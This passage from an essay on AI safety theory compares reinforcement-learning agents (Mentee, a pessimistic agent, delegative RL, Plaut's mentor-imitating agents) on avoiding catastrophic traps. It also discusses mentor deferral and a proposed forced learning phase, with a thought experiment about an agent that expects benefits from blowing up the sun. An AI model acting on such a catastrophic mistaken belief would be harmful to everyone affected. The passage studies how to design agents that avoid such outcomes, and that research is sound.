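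To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one environment and one policy for the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if its own worst-case value is 0, or if the mentor's value in the drawn environment exceeds that worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of a trap and assigns a 10% probability that the mentor always pulls the lever. It can then defer only if it draws both the harmless world and that policy. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below the 0.4 difference between the two values one time in five. The agent therefore defers with probability $0.01 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.0002$ per step, or after about 5,000 steps on average. If the mentor then pulls the lever and receives 0.9, the agent no longer fears the trap.

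Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. Given a complexity class of events, the designers can choose the set of environments so that, for any event in the class, a high enough $\beta$ makes it as likely as they wish that either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event.

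A simpler safeguard would be a supervisor who steps in before a dangerous action. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this is enough, because people may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even if they would never carry it out by accident themselves. Their agent relies on people not causing such disasters by accident, so it doesn't need the supervisor to recognise the danger.

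The pessimistic agent keeps more spurious fears than AIXI does. If it assigns 10% probability to a trap that doesn't exist, it earns 0.5 per step where AIXI and Mentee would earn 0.9. If the trap is real, AIXI and Mentee end up in hell, while the pessimistic agent still earns 0.5 per step. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good in practice. Designers can use the parameter $\beta$ to choose a less extreme degree of pessimism.

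### A spurious trap that the mentor also avoids

Suppose the untried lever is harmless, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a trap. The mentor never touches the lever, perhaps from the same unfounded fear or from habit.

| Design | Belief in the trap in the long run | Reward per step | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | 50% | 0.5 | Holds, since the mentor also earns 0.5 |
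| Delegative reinforcement learning | 100% | 0.5 | Does not apply, since the adviser is not sane |
| Pessimistic agent, $\beta = 0.95$ | 50% | 0.5 | Holds, since the mentor also earns 0.5 |

Mentee may defer at first because it is unsure what the mentor will do. Once it knows that the mentor always uses the safe lever, it has nothing more to learn from deferring and stops. It still believes there is a 50% chance that the other lever is a trap, which is enough to make it avoid that lever. The pessimistic agent ends up in the same position, but it would have avoided the lever even with a 10% belief.

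Kosoy's agent becomes certain of its mistaken fear if its adviser avoids the lever out of superstition. The agent assumes that a sane adviser would sometimes pull a harmless lever, so it takes the adviser's avoidance as proof of a trap. After 44 delegated steps, it drops the correct description of the lever from its list of hypotheses. The same inference would protect the agent from a real trap that the adviser had good reason to avoid.

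The agents of Plaut and colleagues hold no beliefs about traps, but they too would never touch the lever. They take an action only if the mentor has taken it in a similar situation, and this mentor has never touched the lever. Their regret is zero because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor.

An agent with a mentor recovers from fears that the mentor's behaviour contradicts, but it cannot rely on the mentor to correct a fear that the mentor also acts on. The agent can exceed the mentor's performance by making better use of what the mentor shows it, as Mentee did in the maze.

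### A forced learning phase

An operator could go further than a mentor by making the agent try actions that nobody would normally choose. In the forum discussion of the dogmatic prior, one participant proposed a *pure learning phase*, in which the operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to produce many different outputs until it stops believing that they lead to hell. The participant didn't think a single correct prior existed, but expected all universal priors to lead to the same beliefs after a long enough phase, though the phase might have to be extremely long if the prior is absurd.

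The training phase would defeat Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which stops affecting the agent's choices after one forced departure from its policy, but not a dogma that starts later. In one such environment, departures from the policy are harmless for the first million steps and lead to hell after that. This environment predicts everything in a million-step training phase as well as the true environment does, so training doesn't change their relative odds. Its program is only slightly longer than the original dogma's, since it adds only the starting step. A bad prior could make this environment as probable as Leike and Hutter made theirs.

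Another participant asked how the operator would know that the agent had explored enough, using the example of the agent that expects great benefits from blowing up the sun. No operator could correct this belief by forcing the agent to try, because the attempt would cause the disaster that the training was supposed to prevent. Nor could an operator correct a mistaken fear of an action that the operator also considers too dangerous to try. The operator can only test actions whose risks they believe are acceptable, and those beliefs may also be wrong.

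The objector argued that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced to, while an agent with a bad prior may leave training with false beliefs that cause a disaster later. A learning phase would be useful for priors in between, if someone could show that a certain amount of forced exploration reliably turns them into good ones. The objector knew of nobody who had proposed such a prior.

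The proposer replied that a system would still need training even if we had a formula for the right prior. A real system couldn't work out all the consequences of the formula at once, so it would in effect start with an approximation of that prior. This is a good reason to have a learning phase, but it doesn't answer the objection. More computation can improve the approximation, but it won't correct the belief about the sun if that belief is exactly what a bad prior implies.

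The proposer also wanted the system to start in a mode with guarantees that don't depend on a prior, and to switch to maximising expected reward only once it was more capable than people. Such guarantees usually require the learner to try everything, so the plan needs a setting where a weak system cannot do permanent damage. The switch also comes just when the system gains access to actions it could never try before.

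For the agent that hopes to gain from blowing up the sun, a cautious decision rule offers more protection than training. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent could keep believing in the benefits and would still leave the sun alone, as long as it assigned no more than 95% probability to the environment in which the explosion is beneficial. The set of environments it considers would then include one in which the explosion is a disaster.
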